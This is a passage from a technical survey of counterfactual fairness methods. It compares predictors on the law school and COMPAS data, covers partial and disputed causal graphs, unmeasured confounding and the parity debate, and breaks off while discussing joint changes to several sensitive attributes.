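
LSAT = b₂ + r₂R + s₂S + e₂

FYA = b₃ + r₃R + s₃S + e₃.

Kusner and colleagues fitted the GPA and LSAT equations by regression on race and sex. They then used each student's two residuals, e₁ and e₂, to predict FYA.

Some invented coefficients show how this works. Let R be 1 for students of a disadvantaged race and S be 1 for women, and suppose the regressions give

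GPA = 3.2 − 0.3R + 0.1S + e₁

LSAT = 37 − 5R − S + e₂.

A woman of the disadvantaged race has a GPA of 3.4 and an LSAT score of 36. The equations predict 3.0 and 31 for her, so her residuals are 0.4 and 5. If R and S are both set to 0, the predictions become 3.2 and 37, and adding her residuals gives a counterfactual GPA of 3.6 and LSAT score of 42. Subtracting the new predictions from these scores gives the same residuals, so Fair Add predicts the same FYA for her in both worlds.

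Race and sex enter these equations as separate terms, with no interaction. In the example, race lowers GPA by 0.3 for women and men alike. Suppose the true figures were 0.4 for women and 0.2 for men, in a survey with equally many students of each combination of race and sex. The regression would still estimate 0.3 for everyone. Women of the disadvantaged race would then have an average residual of −0.05, as would men of the other race. Fair Add would treat that −0.05 as something about the students themselves, although for the women it comes from the combined effect of race and sex. In the Level 2 model's LSAT equation, the exponential makes the effects of race and sex multiply, but the equation's form imposes this pattern regardless of the data.

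The table gives each predictor's root mean squared error (RMSE), a measure of the typical size of its mistakes. Full and Unaware are ordinary predictors that Kusner and colleagues included for comparison.

| Predictor | Inputs | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Full | GPA, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | GPA, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair Add | residuals of GPA and LSAT | 0.918 |
| Fair K | estimated knowledge | 0.929 |

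The differences in error look small, but they are large relative to how much the models improve on predicting the same grade for everyone. *Towards Counterfactual Fairness through Auxiliary Variables* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports an RMSE of 0.940 for that constant prediction, using 20,412 students from the same survey. Full's error is about 7 percent lower than that, and Fair K's is about 1 percent lower. The comparison is rough because the samples differ, and Fair K had a lower RMSE, 0.904, when Tian and colleagues ran it themselves. All these errors are measured against actual first-year grades, which Kusner and colleagues believe are biased by race and sex.

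To test whether Full and Unaware were fair, Kusner and colleagues assumed that the fitted Level 2 model was true. They used it to generate artificial students, first with their actual race and sex and then with a different race or sex, and compared the two distributions of predicted grades. For Full, the distributions differed when race changed but not when sex changed. Unaware showed a similar pattern, with smaller differences. Changing sex had little effect because the fitted weights for men and women were similar (0.93 and 1.06 in the GPA equation, and 1.1 for both in the LSAT equation). Kusner and colleagues did not report a test that changed race and sex together.

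This test shows how the ordinary predictors would behave in a world that follows the Level 2 model. It gives no evidence that Fair K is fair to actual students, because Fair K is fair in that world by design. Kusner and colleagues anticipated this criticism and replied that researchers normally evaluate causal methods in simulations where the assumptions hold, and that validating the causal model is a separate task with its own literature. That is reasonable for introducing a definition, but a law school would need to validate the causal model before relying on the predictor.

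### Combining actual and counterfactual records

The symmetric method of Zuo and colleagues averages a person's features over every value of A. With two races and two sexes, that means averaging the actual record and three counterfactual ones. The analyst needs the full set of structural equations to compute the counterfactual records, as for FairLearning at Level 3.

Zuo and colleagues tested the symmetric method with sex as the only sensitive attribute. They measured unfairness by the total effect, which is the average absolute difference between the predictions for a person and for their counterfactual self. One task was to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000. An ordinary predictor was right 81.4 percent of the time, with a total effect of 0.234. The symmetric method was right 79.5 percent of the time and cut the total effect to 0.013. A predictor restricted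 to non-descendants was right 76.0 percent of the time.

The law school results were weaker. The total effect fell from 0.135 to 0.066 under one causal model, but only from 0.134 to 0.108 under another, where a simpler method that penalizes unfairness reached 0.099. The method's guarantee assumes a known causal model, but here neural networks estimated the model and the background variables, which is probably why some unfairness remained. Because sex does not cause race, the law school predictor also used race as an ordinary input, so even a perfect version would have been fair only with respect to sex.

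Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, worked out how accurate a counterfactually fair predictor can be. They start with the most accurate predictor, φ, whether or not it is fair. They apply it to the person's actual record (x, a) and counterfactual record (x′, a′), and weight the results by each group's share of the population:

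fair prediction = P(A = a) φ(x, a) + P(A = a′) φ(x′, a′).

Suppose a quarter of students have A = 1. Among students with the same background U, those with A = 1 average 2.0 in law school and those with A = 0 average 3.0. A fair predictor has to make the same prediction for all of them. The prediction with the smallest squared error is their overall average, 0.25 × 2.0 + 0.75 × 3.0 = 2.75.

This prediction is 0.75 too high on average for the first group and 0.25 too low for the second. The mean squared error therefore rises by 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. Zhou and colleagues prove the general formula

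added error = Var(A) × average over U of (gap between the groups' mean outcomes at that U)².

In the example, Var(A) is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 and the gap is 1. For yes-or-no outcomes and cross-entropy, a standard loss function, the added error is I(A; Y | U), the information A gives about Y once U is known. No predictor that satisfies the criterion exactly can do better.

The added error is zero in the red-car example, because accidents there depend only on U. In the city that predicts arrests, where Y = 2U + A, the gap is 1 at every U and the added error equals the variance of A. The fair predictor does worse there only because it does not reproduce the effect of segregated housing on the arrest records, so it is odd to call this a loss of accuracy in the usual sense.

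The proof assumes that A has two values and is independent of U, and that a person's record and group determine U exactly. Zhou and colleagues say the result extends to attributes with more values. The analyst also has to supply the counterfactual records. If these are estimates, the resulting unfairness is limited. For example, if φ changes by at most 0.02 grade points for each LSAT point, and every estimated counterfactual score is within 5 points of the true one, the total effect is at most 0.1 grade points. However, nobody can check the 5-point limit, because counterfactual scores are never observed.

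*Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (Guldogan, Sarna and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches on the law school data, using simple linear predictors and race, coded as white or non-white, as the sensitive attribute. The ordinary predictor had a mean squared error of 0.758. The error was 0.829 for a predictor that used only U, 0.827 for the symmetric method and 0.828 for the optimal mixture. All three fair methods therefore raised the error by about 9 percent.

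It mattered much more on artificial data with nonlinear equations, where the errors were 1.112, 0.832 and 0.826. When a record determines U exactly, the counterfactual features can be calculated from U, so they add no information. They can still help a linear predictor, which cannot reconstruct a nonlinear relationship from U alone.

Averaging over attribute swaps does not have the same effect. In *CAFP*, Arévalo and Oliva (2026) average a finished model's predictions for a person's record and for a copy with only the sensitive attribute flipped. They prove that this removes direct dependence on the attribute. But averaging leaves unchanged a predictor such as Ŷ = X, which never used the attribute directly.

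Dong and Quan (2026), in *Efficient and Interpretable Transformer for Counterfactual Fairness*, also work without a causal model, whose assumptions they consider hard to validate. For uses such as insurance pricing, they train a neural network to pass the attribute swap for one sensitive attribute.

### Correcting a finished predictor

An institution may be unable to retrain a predictor that it bought. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the predictions instead. It makes the Level 2 assumption that each student has an unobserved ability, which is independent of sex and which the analyst can calculate from the student's record and sex.

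Under this assumption, they prove that counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity among people of the same ability. At each level of ability, predictions must have the same distribution for women and men. The most accurate correction preserves each student's rank among students of the same sex and ability. Suppose a woman's predicted grade is at the 80th percentile among women of her ability, and that percentile is 2.9 for those women and 3.3 for men of the same ability. If the groups are equally large, her corrected prediction is the average, 3.1. A man at the 80th percentile among men of that ability also gets 3.1.

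The equivalence relies on how Generali Lince and colleagues construct the counterfactual. They keep a student's ability fixed but draw chance events again, such as whether a noisy neighbor disturbed the student's homework, so the counterfactual student may have different luck.

The method does not need equations for the grades, or outcomes for the people whose records it uses to make the correction, but it needs enough of those people to estimate each group's distribution within bands of similar ability. Generali Lince and colleagues prove a bound on the remaining unfairness that shrinks roughly with the cube root of the sample size, so halving the bound takes about eight times as many people. Narrower bands make the comparisons more precise, but they can leave very few members of a small group in some bands.

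### Fair ranges of predictions

Some predictors report a range instead of a single number. Conformal prediction is a common way to choose a range that contains the true outcome with a set probability, such as 90 percent. The analyst measures how far the predictions were from the outcomes for people left out of the training data, then finds the distance that 90 percent of these errors stay within. If that distance is 1.4, a student with a predicted grade of 3.0 gets the range 1.6 to 4.4. But if the same student's predicted grade would have been 2.0 had their race been different, the range would have been 0.6 to 3.4.

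Guldogan and colleagues remove this difference by changing how they measure distance. For each possible grade, they average its distances from the actual and counterfactual predictions, then find the cutoff for these averages as before. If the two predictions are 3.0 and 2.0 and the cutoff is 1.5, the range runs from 1 to 4 in both worlds. The method needs a counterfactual record for each value of A, and its proof relies on the same assumptions about U as Zhou and colleagues' proof.

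On the law school data, the ordinary 90 percent ranges had an average width of 2.85, and a student's actual and counterfactual ranges shared about 60 percent of the area they jointly covered. The fair ranges were identical in the actual and counterfactual cases, had an average width of 3.11, and still contained the true grade 90 percent of the time. When Guldogan and colleagues added noise to the background variables, the two fair ranges differed by only about 3 percent.

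The method has the advantage of leaving the original predictor and its accuracy unchanged, but the predictor therefore remains unfair. Its predictions still changed by an average of 0.72 when race changed. A law school would treat the student and their counterfactual self alike if it used only the ranges, but not if it also looked at the predicted grade. Ranges built on the fair predictors were slightly narrower on these data, at about 2.96.

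### Attempts to use less causal knowledge

Tian and colleagues keep the knowledge variable K but change how race relates to the outcome. They replace the arrow from race to first-year grades with an unobserved auxiliary variable, S′, that causes both:

race ← S′ → grades.

S′ is not a descendant of race, so a predictor may use it under the 2017 lemma. A second unobserved variable, S″, depends on the outcome. During training, a penalty pulls S′ and S″ toward each other. The analyst sets the strength of this penalty to trade accuracy for fairness.

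The improvement on real law school data was small. RMSE fell from 0.904 for Fair K to 0.902, and a measure of the distance between actual and counterfactual predictions fell from 3.98 to 3.88. On artificial data modeled on the survey, RMSE fell from 0.894 to 0.874. On the artificial data, doubling the strength of the penalty reduced the distance from 3.91 to 2.82 but raised RMSE from 0.875 to 0.909.

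The method still needs a causal graph, which now has more unobserved variables, and it is only approximately fair. It also conflicts with the rule that any cause of a sensitive attribute should also be treated as sensitive. S′ causes race, so an analyst who follows that rule could no longer use S′ for prediction.

In *FairPFN*, Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025) present a predictor that does not require the user to supply a causal graph. FairPFN is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, trained on data from about 1.5 million artificial causal models. For each model, the researchers generated a biased dataset in which a sensitive attribute affected other variables, then deleted the arrows leaving the attribute and generated the outcomes again. FairPFN learned to predict these fair outcomes from the biased data. To use it, an analyst supplies a new dataset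 and identifies the column containing the sensitive attribute.

On 40 percent of 600 artificial datasets, no competing method beat FairPFN on both fairness and accuracy, although some competitors had access to the true causal quantities. On the law school and census data, the average effect of race on FairPFN's predictions was below 0.01. No law student's predicted probability differed by more than 0.05 from their counterfactual self's. The competitor that averages actual and counterfactual predictions did well, as the result of Zhou and colleagues would suggest, and FairPFN's predictions were close to that average.

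FairPFN still needs causal assumptions. Data alone cannot determine an individual's counterfactual, so its predictions depend partly on which causal models were common in its training. Robertson and colleagues also had to choose a causal graph for the law school data to calculate the counterfactuals in their test. Their graph has arrows from GPA to LSAT and from LSAT to first-year grades that the 2017 graph lacks.

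Every artificial model in FairPFN's training data had exactly one sensitive attribute, with two values and no causes. When Robertson and colleagues tested FairPFN on data with several sensitive attributes, it behaved like an ordinary classifier and did not remove their effects. On the law school data, it reduced the influence of race, but its predictions were more strongly correlated with sex than those of the ordinary classifier. Robertson and colleagues suggest training a future version on models with several sensitive attributes and deleting the arrows that leave each of them.

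## When the graph is incomplete, disputed or wrong

A predictor's counterfactual fairness depends on the causal graph being correct, and analysts seldom know the whole graph. They may know that two variables are related but not which one affects the other. They may disagree with colleagues about the graph, or suspect a common cause that nobody recorded. Researchers have developed remedies for each of these problems, but all of them still require some causal assumptions, though usually fewer than a complete graph would.

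### Arrows whose direction is unknown

Causal discovery recovers part of a causal graph by searching data for patterns of dependence. Suppose a search finds that sex and grades are related, but not among students with the same study time. The chains sex → study time → grades and sex ← study time ← grades both produce that pattern, so the data fit both equally well. In the graph sex → study time ← grades, however, sex and grades are unrelated overall but related among students with the same study time. The search can therefore determine the direction of some arrows, but it leaves others as lines without a direction.

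Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022) showed how to build a Level 1 predictor from such a partly directed graph in *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*. This Zuo is not the one who proposed the symmetric method. A variable is a definite descendant of A if it descends from A in every fully directed graph that fits the partial one, a definite non-descendant if it does so in none of them, and a possible descendant otherwise. Their algorithm sorts the variables into these groups without listing all the graphs, because there can be an enormous number of them.

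A predictor that uses only definite non-descendants is counterfactually fair whichever graph is true. It may have few inputs, so the researchers also tried adding the possible descendants. They tested both versions on artificial data from 100 random graphs of each size. The table gives the averages for graphs with 10 variables. Unfairness is the absolute difference between a person's actual and counterfactual predictions.

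| Inputs to the predictor | Unfairness | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.288 | 0.621 |
| Everything except A | 0.200 | 0.637 |
| Definite non-descendants and possible descendants | 0.023 | 1.031 |
| True non-descendants | 0 | 1.065 |
| Definite non-descendants | 0 | 1.137 |

Most of the added error comes from excluding the descendants of A. Not knowing the direction of some edges raises the error only from 1.065 to 1.137.

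Even this cost disappears if nothing in the graph causes the sensitive attribute. Suppose a search has produced

sex → study time — going out,

with no line between sex and going out. If going out affected study time, two arrows would meet at study time, and the data would show the pattern that meeting arrows leave. The search did not find that pattern, so study time must affect going out, which makes going out a descendant of sex. If there had been a line between sex and going out, it could only have pointed away from sex, and going out would again be a descendant. The same reasoning works step by step along longer paths. Some lines between other variables may never get a direction, but Zuo, Liu and colleagues prove that no variable's status remains in doubt. The analyst can choose the same inputs as someone who knew the full graph.

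They applied this result to the mathematics grades of 395 students. The search found four descendants of sex: study time, going out, and drinking on weekdays and at weekends. A predictor without them had an RMSE of 3.51, compared with 3.49 for one that used every variable. Its measured unfairness was necessarily zero because the counterfactuals relied on the same learned graph. With so few records, a search can easily miss a weak effect and omit its arrow from the graph. The method also assumes that the variables have no unrecorded common causes and that the records are not a biased sample.

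It is safe to assume that nothing causes the attribute when the attribute is sex in a school survey. For other attributes, the researchers justify the assumption by closure under ancestry, but Silva says that closure was never a fundamental property of counterfactual fairness. An analyst who leaves a cause of the attribute off the list of sensitive attributes must therefore go back to sorting variables into definite and possible descendants.

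### Experts who disagree about the graph

Sometimes analysts have several complete models and no way to choose among them. Russell, Kusner and colleagues (2017), in *When Worlds Collide*, proposed training one predictor to be approximately fair under all of them. For each model, the computer works out a person's counterfactual record and compares the two predictions. It ignores a gap smaller than a tolerance ε and penalizes the excess. Training minimizes

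prediction error + λ × (sum over models of the average excess gap),

where the excess gap is max(0, |actual prediction − counterfactual prediction| − ε), added up over the other values of A. The weight λ sets how much accuracy the predictor will give up to reduce the penalty. A stricter version penalizes the worst excess gap under each model instead of the average.

The two models of the entrance test show why a tolerance is useful. In the rival model, people with A = 0 score 6 − U. For the person with A = 1 and X = 5, the predictor Ŷ = X − A had a gap of 0 under the original model and 2 under the rival. With a tolerance of 0.5, the excess is 0 under the original and 1.5 under the rival.

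Exact fairness under both models would require the predictor to treat any two values of X − A equally far above and below 3, such as 4 and 2, alike. It could use how unusual an applicant was but not whether the applicant was unusually good or bad, which would make it useless to a college. Allowing small departures from exact fairness lets the predictor keep some useful information, but the analyst has to decide how much unfairness to allow.

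The approach protects people only if the true model is on the list or close to one that is. The penalty is summed over the models, so five variants of one expert's graph can outweigh another expert's single graph in the compromise, unless λ is large enough to enforce the tolerance under every model.

### Hidden common causes

Suppose race affects college grades, and grades affect a test score. An analyst who draws race → grades → test score might overlook family wealth, which raises both grades and scores. If the true equation is

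test score = grades + error,

the regression will overstate the effect of grades, because students with high grades also tend to be wealthy. Say it estimates 1.5 instead of 1. A student with A = 1, grades of 5 and a test score of 6 has a residual of 6 − 7.5 = −1.5. If the student's grades would have been 4 with A = 0, the score would have been 5 and the residual 5 − 6 = −1. A Level 3 predictor uses the residual because it is supposed to stay the same when race changes, but here it does not.

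Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, asked how much unfairness a given amount of unmeasured confounding could cause. They adapted a sensitivity analysis method that goes back at least to Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer. The analyst trains a fair predictor assuming that the error terms are uncorrelated, then refits the causal model with a chosen correlation between them. The analyst uses the refitted model to generate counterfactual records and runs the original predictor on them. Unfairness is measured as the average squared change in the predictions.

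With two error terms, the analyst can repeat this for a range of correlations. With more than two, the analyst has to search for the most damaging combination of correlations within a limit, because the worst case need not have every correlation at its maximum. The analyst can also find the smallest correlation that would cause unacceptable unfairness and ask experts whether it is plausible, since data generally cannot settle that.

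On the law school data, unfairness rose quickly as the correlation moved away from zero, changed little between about 0.1 and 0.9, and rose again near 1. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that a slightly wrong model caused the initial jump and numerical problems caused the later rise. They found a similar curve using a survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service, where they predicted health from satisfaction with the job, the manager and the organization, with race as the sensitive attribute.

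Their law school graph has arrows from race to both grades and test scores, which may help explain why large correlations did so little damage. If the analyst in the example above had also drawn an arrow from race to test scores, the regression would have given race a negative coefficient that exactly offset the overstated effect of grades, and the residual would have stayed the same in both worlds. Hidden common causes are more dangerous when the graph also leaves out an effect of the sensitive attribute.

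In both datasets, the fair predictor's worst-case unfairness stayed below that of two ordinary predictors. The comparison is loose because the ordinary predictors' "unfairness" was the squared distance between their predictions and the fair predictor's, so any disagreement with the fair predictor counted as unfairness. The method also assumes that the graph is otherwise right and that the error terms have bell-curve distributions and are added to the rest of each equation.

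### Counterfactuals that the data leave open

Even with a correct graph, the data may be compatible with many answers to a counterfactual question. Suppose 60 percent of people with A = 1 pass a test, 80 percent of people with A = 0 pass, and nothing confounds the comparison. Then between 50 and 100 percent of the people with A = 1 who failed would have passed with A = 0. The share is at least half because changing everyone in the group to A = 0 would raise the pass rate by 20 percentage points, and that increase can come only from the 40 percent who failed. It could be as high as 100 percent if some of those who passed would have failed with A = 0. Only an assumption about individuals can narrow this range.

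Wu, Zhang and Wu proposed bounds for counterfactual fairness in 2019. Silva now calls *When Worlds Collide* an "early but primitive example" of this approach. In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim compute intervals without assuming linear equations. They can do this because a limited number of background types can reproduce any model's results when every recorded variable has a few possible values. In their COMPAS analysis for race, which has four yes-or-no variables, 17 values for each background variable are enough. The graph for sex has six variables and needs 65 values. They sample thousands of models that fit the data and the graph, calculate the effect in each, and report the range containing 95 percent of the results.

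The intervals for sex were wide. For a woman charged with a misdemeanor who had at most two prior charges, being male would have raised the chance of a high risk score by between 8 and 47 percentage points. For a woman charged with a felony who had more than two prior charges, being male would have lowered the chance by between 2 and 41 points. For the other two combinations of charge and record, the intervals included zero. An average over all women could have hidden this reversal.

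The graph had already fixed the effect of race on the score at zero, yet African-American defendants were about 25 percentage points more likely than others to receive a high score. Under the graph, the whole difference came from common causes of race and the score, such as where defendants lived. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim argue that this difference should count as unfair too, even though it does not violate counterfactual fairness as they apply it.

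A 95 percent interval is also narrower than the full range of possible answers. When the data cannot distinguish two models, their relative weight comes from the probabilities that the researchers assigned before seeing the data, so different starting probabilities could move the ends of the interval.

### Graphs learned from data

*Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2025) generates the competing graphs automatically, whereas *When Worlds Collide* left that task to experts. The method audits an existing classifier. The analyst supplies restrictions, such as "nothing causes race", but not a complete graph. The method draws many random resamples of the data, runs a causal search on each, and keeps every complete graph compatible with each result. It then fits a linear causal model to each graph and generates counterfactual records.

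For each model, the audit reports two rates. The positive switch rate is the share of people with a negative prediction who would get a positive one if their sensitive attribute changed. The negative switch rate is the share of people with a positive prediction who would get a negative one if their sensitive attribute changed. If 200 people have negative predictions and 50 of them would switch, the positive switch rate is 25 percent. The spread of each rate across the models shows how much the verdict depends on the graph.

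The audit also uses entropy to measure how much the graphs differ. An arrow that appears in all the graphs or in none contributes 0, and an arrow that appears in half of them contributes the maximum of 1. The average over arrows shows how much the graphs differ overall, but not whether the differences matter for fairness. On census data about income, restricting the order of causes raised the entropy for the descendants of sex from 0.65 to 0.76, but also led to a more confident verdict that the classifiers were unfair to women.

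In a test with artificial data, a logistic regression predicted an outcome from two variables, X₁ and X₂. The results for the positive switch rate depended heavily on the restrictions.

| Restriction on the search | Average positive switch rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 0 to 60.0% |
| A comes before X₁ and X₂ | 57.9% | 50.0 to 66.7% |
| No arrow from A to X₁ | 0.4% | 0 to 6.7% |

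Without restrictions on the graph, the audit was inconclusive about whether the classifier was fair. Requiring A to come first made the classifier look clearly unfair, and forbidding one arrow made it look almost perfectly fair. The interval was fairly narrow in both cases, so a narrow interval does not show that a restriction is correct.

Valério and colleagues also trained three classifiers on the Florida records behind the COMPAS debate to predict who would reoffend within two years. In the causal graph, they required race, age and sex to come before criminal history and allowed no arrows among those three attributes. Among white defendants whom the classifiers predicted would not reoffend, between 27 and 42 percent would have received the opposite prediction had they been African-American. For the middle classifier, both ends of the interval were 28.8 percent.

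These results seem to contradict the finding that race has no effect on the COMPAS score. Part of the explanation is that Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim audited the commercial score, while Valério and colleagues audited new classifiers. But they also made different assumptions about the same kind of records. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim used a search that allows for hidden common causes, and their final graph explains the link between race and the score that way. Valério and colleagues used a search that assumes there are none, so once race is placed first in the causal order, any link between race and prior convictions has to be an effect of race. Their intervals cover uncertainty about which arrows to draw, but not about the assumption of no hidden common causes or the use of linear equations.

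### Can a statistical test replace the graph?

Given these difficulties, a test that needs only the data would be useful. *Achieving Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Structural Causal Model* (Duong, Li and Xu, 2023) uses a neural network to compress each record into a representation Z. One predictor uses only Z, while another also uses the sensitive attributes. The network is trained to produce a Z that gives good predictions and leaves the second predictor no advantage.

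This condition does not guarantee counterfactual fairness. Suppose X = A + U, and the outcome is X plus luck. Given X, A adds no information about the outcome, so the second predictor has no advantage when Z = X. But a predictor based on X still gives 5 in one world and 4 in the other. Duong and colleagues intend Z to be independent of the sensitive attributes, but their training objective does not require it.

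Demographic parity is a more direct candidate because it requires independence between A and the predictions themselves. Rosenblatt and Witter called it basically equivalent to counterfactual fairness and offered proofs in both directions.

The argument that counterfactual fairness implies parity relies on the assumption that the background variables U are independent of A. Silva accepts the result for predictors that use only U, but not for those that use other non-descendants of A that are associated with it.

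Even a predictor that uses only U can violate parity when A and X do not determine U. In an appendix to the 2017 paper, Kusner and colleagues prove parity only for background variables that A and X determine. If test scores are a noisier sign of knowledge in one group, the estimates of knowledge for that group will stay closer to the average. Fewer of its members will then have very high predictions, even if actual knowledge has the same distribution in both groups.

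The dispute arose over the other direction, from parity to counterfactual fairness. Rosenblatt and Witter start with a predictor that satisfies parity and has no causal model. They define U as the prediction. Parity makes this U independent of A, and a predictor that outputs U does not change when A changes. They conclude that any predictor with parity becomes counterfactually fair after a trivial modification. They acknowledge earlier work showing that parity does not guarantee fairness under a *given* causal model, and reply that they are free to build their own.

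Silva objects that calling a prediction U does not make it a cause of anything. In both models of the entrance test, the predictor Ŷ = X − A satisfies demographic parity, because U and 6 − U have the same distribution, but it is counterfactually fair only under the original model. If the owner of a predictor may choose the causal model after seeing the predictions, the criterion can no longer rule out any predictor that satisfies parity.

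Rosenblatt and Witter also reported that two simple methods for achieving parity did better on fairness, accuracy and speed than three methods from the 2017 paper. Silva disputes the comparison, arguing that Rosenblatt and Witter's version of Level 1 used every variable except the sensitive attributes, which is fairness through unawareness and the opposite of what Level 1 requires. Silva also argues that when a Level 3 predictor fails a fairness test on real data, the failure may only show that its causal model was wrong.

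Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, asked which causal graphs make a statistical criterion match counterfactual fairness. They found that a different criterion matches it for each of three sources of bias.

With measurement error, the error in the recorded outcome depends on A, as in the city's arrest records. The part of the record that A does not affect is then independent of A, and the matching criterion is demographic parity.

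With selection on the outcome, a person's chance of entering the data depends on both A and Y. For instance, sick people and rich people may both be more likely to have laboratory tests. This selection links A to Y in the data, but the fair predictions are unrelated to A among people with the same Y. In this case, counterfactual fairness corresponds to equalized odds, which requires each group to receive positive predictions at the same rate among people with the same outcome.

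With selection on the predictors, whether a person appears in the data depends on A and on variables that affect Y. For example, a bank may have records only for people who chose to be its customers. Under this kind of selection, counterfactual fairness corresponds to calibration, which means that among people with the same prediction, the same share in each group has a positive outcome.

To illustrate this, Anthis and Veitch added an invented sensitive attribute to census data, introduced each bias in turn and trained a counterfactually fair predictor. The table shows how much the predictor's results differed between groups on each criterion.

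| Source of bias | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | −0.0005 | 0.0906 | −0.8158 |
| Selection on the outcome | 0.1321 | −0.0021 | 0.2225 |
| Selection on the predictors | 0.1428 | 0.0789 | 0.0040 |

In each row, only the matching gap is close to zero. An auditor who applied demographic parity to every case would wrongly reject the fair predictor in two of the three. In the measurement-error data, the fair predictor was less accurate than an ordinary one on the biased outcomes (77.0 against 82.8 percent) but more accurate on the unbiased ones (82.0 against 80.3 percent).

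An analyst needs a graph to know which row applies, so the criteria save work only after someone has identified the source of bias. Anthis and Veitch also assume that nothing in the model causes A and that A and Y are related only through the bias, not because either affects the other. They further assume faithfulness, which rules out causal effects that cancel exactly and so excludes predictors such as X − A, which achieve parity through cancellation. Faithfulness may be reasonable for an unadjusted predictor, but it is much less so for one trained to satisfy parity, since the training may have produced the cancellation. Yet Anthis and Veitch suggest achieving counterfactual fairness with tools that enforce statistical criteria.

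Generali Lince and colleagues found a closer match in 2026 by requiring parity only among people with the same ability. They used artificial data to show how much this differs from overall parity. Ability V runs from 0 to 1, and the recorded score X is V plus noise in one group and −V plus noise in the other, so ability raises scores in the first group and lowers them in the second. Overall parity pairs high scorers from the two groups, even though their abilities are very different. Counterfactual fairness pairs people of equal ability, which matches high scorers in one group with low scorers in the other.

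The match depends on drawing the noise again in the counterfactual world. Both sides of the definition then describe a range of possible results for people with that ability, and we can use data to check whether the two ranges agree. If the noise also had to stay the same, as in a Level 3 model, the problem of individual counterfactuals would return. The result therefore avoids part of the untestable assumption by comparing results for people with the same ability rather than for each individual.

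It also requires ability to be independent of the sensitive attribute and recoverable from the record. On the law school data, the researchers compared Black and white students and estimated ability in two ways. With the Level 2 model from 2017, their correction raised the RMSE by 5.4 percent and left 0.9 percent of the original unfairness among students of equal estimated ability. A method that enforced overall parity raised the RMSE by 5.2 percent and left 8.8 percent of the unfairness. When a neural network estimated ability instead, the correction left 20 percent of the original unfairness, while enforcing overall parity increased unfairness to more than 16 times its original level.

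## Why most methods handle one attribute, and what testing one at a time misses

Most methods described so far, including FairPFN, change one sensitive attribute, often one with only two values. An analyst concerned about both race and sex can run such a method twice, but the two runs can miss unfairness that appears only when both attributes change.

The 2017 definition allows several sensitive attributes, since A can be a set such as race and sex. The lemma of Kusner and colleagues about non-descendants also holds for a set, provided that no chain of arrows leads from any attribute in the set to the predictor's inputs. The narrowing to one attribute begins with a remark about notation, in which they say they often treat A as binary "for simplicity", adding that this "can be generalized".

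Many fairness measures are differences between two groups, so an attribute with two values is convenient. Race and sex with two values each make four groups, such as non-white women, and six pairs to compare. Later researchers often kept the general notation but used only the simple case. Valério and colleagues, for instance, let A stand for "protected attributes" in the plural, then describe a counterfactual in which one "sensitive feature" changes. *Redefining Fairness* (2025), a paper on comparisons between groups, criticizes fairness research for typically assuming that bias comes from a single attribute chosen in advance, when several are often present at once.

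### What current tools accept

Much recent causal software relies on the standard fairness model, a template that spares the analyst from drawing every arrow. As Plečko and Bareinboim define it, the analyst sorts the variables into four groups:

- one sensitive attribute, which they assume has two values;
- the outcome;
- confounders, which are associated with the attribute but not caused by it;
- mediators, which the attribute may affect and which may affect the outcome.

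Only the sensitive attribute has to be a single variable with two values. There can be any number of confounders and mediators, including none, and they can take any number of values.

A second sensitive attribute therefore has to go into one of the other groups. When Plečko and Bareinboim apply the template to the COMPAS records, race is the sensitive attribute, coded as white or non-white, and sex and age are confounders. Non-white defendants were 9 percentage points more likely to be classified as high-risk. The method divides this gap into a direct effect of race, an effect through criminal history and the current charge, and a "spurious" part due to sex and age. Sex appears only as a possible explanation for the racial gap. Testing whether the score is unfair to women or men would require a second analysis, with sex as the sensitive attribute and race as a confounder, and neither analysis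 would change race and sex together.

Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*, built the same template into a tool called FairMind, which calculates these effects and has a language model write them up. The user names one sensitive attribute, the outcome, the mediators and the confounders. If the attribute has more than two values, the user divides them into a protected set and the rest, and FairMind averages the effects over every pair with one value from each set.

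Such an average can hide effects that cancel each other out. In an example on race and income, the total effects for the six pairs ranged from −0.126 to 0.095 but averaged 0.006. Berarducci and colleagues warn about this cancellation and suggest looking at the individual pairs as well.

Their examples also show how much the results can depend on which variables are treated as confounders and which as mediators. In one analysis of census data, education was the only confounder and working hours the only mediator. Women were about 19 percentage points more likely than men to have a low income, and the direct effect of sex accounted for about 16 of those points. A second analysis used family relationship and native country as confounders, and working hours and occupation as mediators. There the gap was about 17 points, but the total effect of sex was only half a point, and nearly all the rest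 came from family relationship.

That variable has categories such as "husband", so it records both marital status and, for many people, sex. Treating it as a confounder assumes that sex does not affect it, which is hard to defend. In their analysis of race, Berarducci and colleagues treated the same variable as a mediator. An analyst who considered marital status a second sensitive attribute would still have to put it among the template's variables that explain the gap.

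Amazon's open-source library, which Mahajan described in *CausalFairnessInAction* (2025), is more flexible because it accepts a list of sensitive attributes, so a user can enter race and sex together. The user also has to name an advantaged and a disadvantaged group, and each measure compares those two. In the combined analyses, Mahajan compared white men with Black women in the census data, and white women with Black men in COMPAS. The library can therefore change several attributes at once, which is called a joint change, but each run compares only one pair of groups. The census comparison leaves out white women and Black men, and the user has to know in advance which groups to choose.

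Other researchers leave combinations of attributes to the user. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) presents a method for finding unfair treatment by neural networks and states that it does not handle combinations. The paper suggests running the method again for each combination, which is different from running it once for race and once for sex.

### A joint change can reveal what separate changes miss

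Suppose a college accepts every applicant who scores at least 20, and the score is

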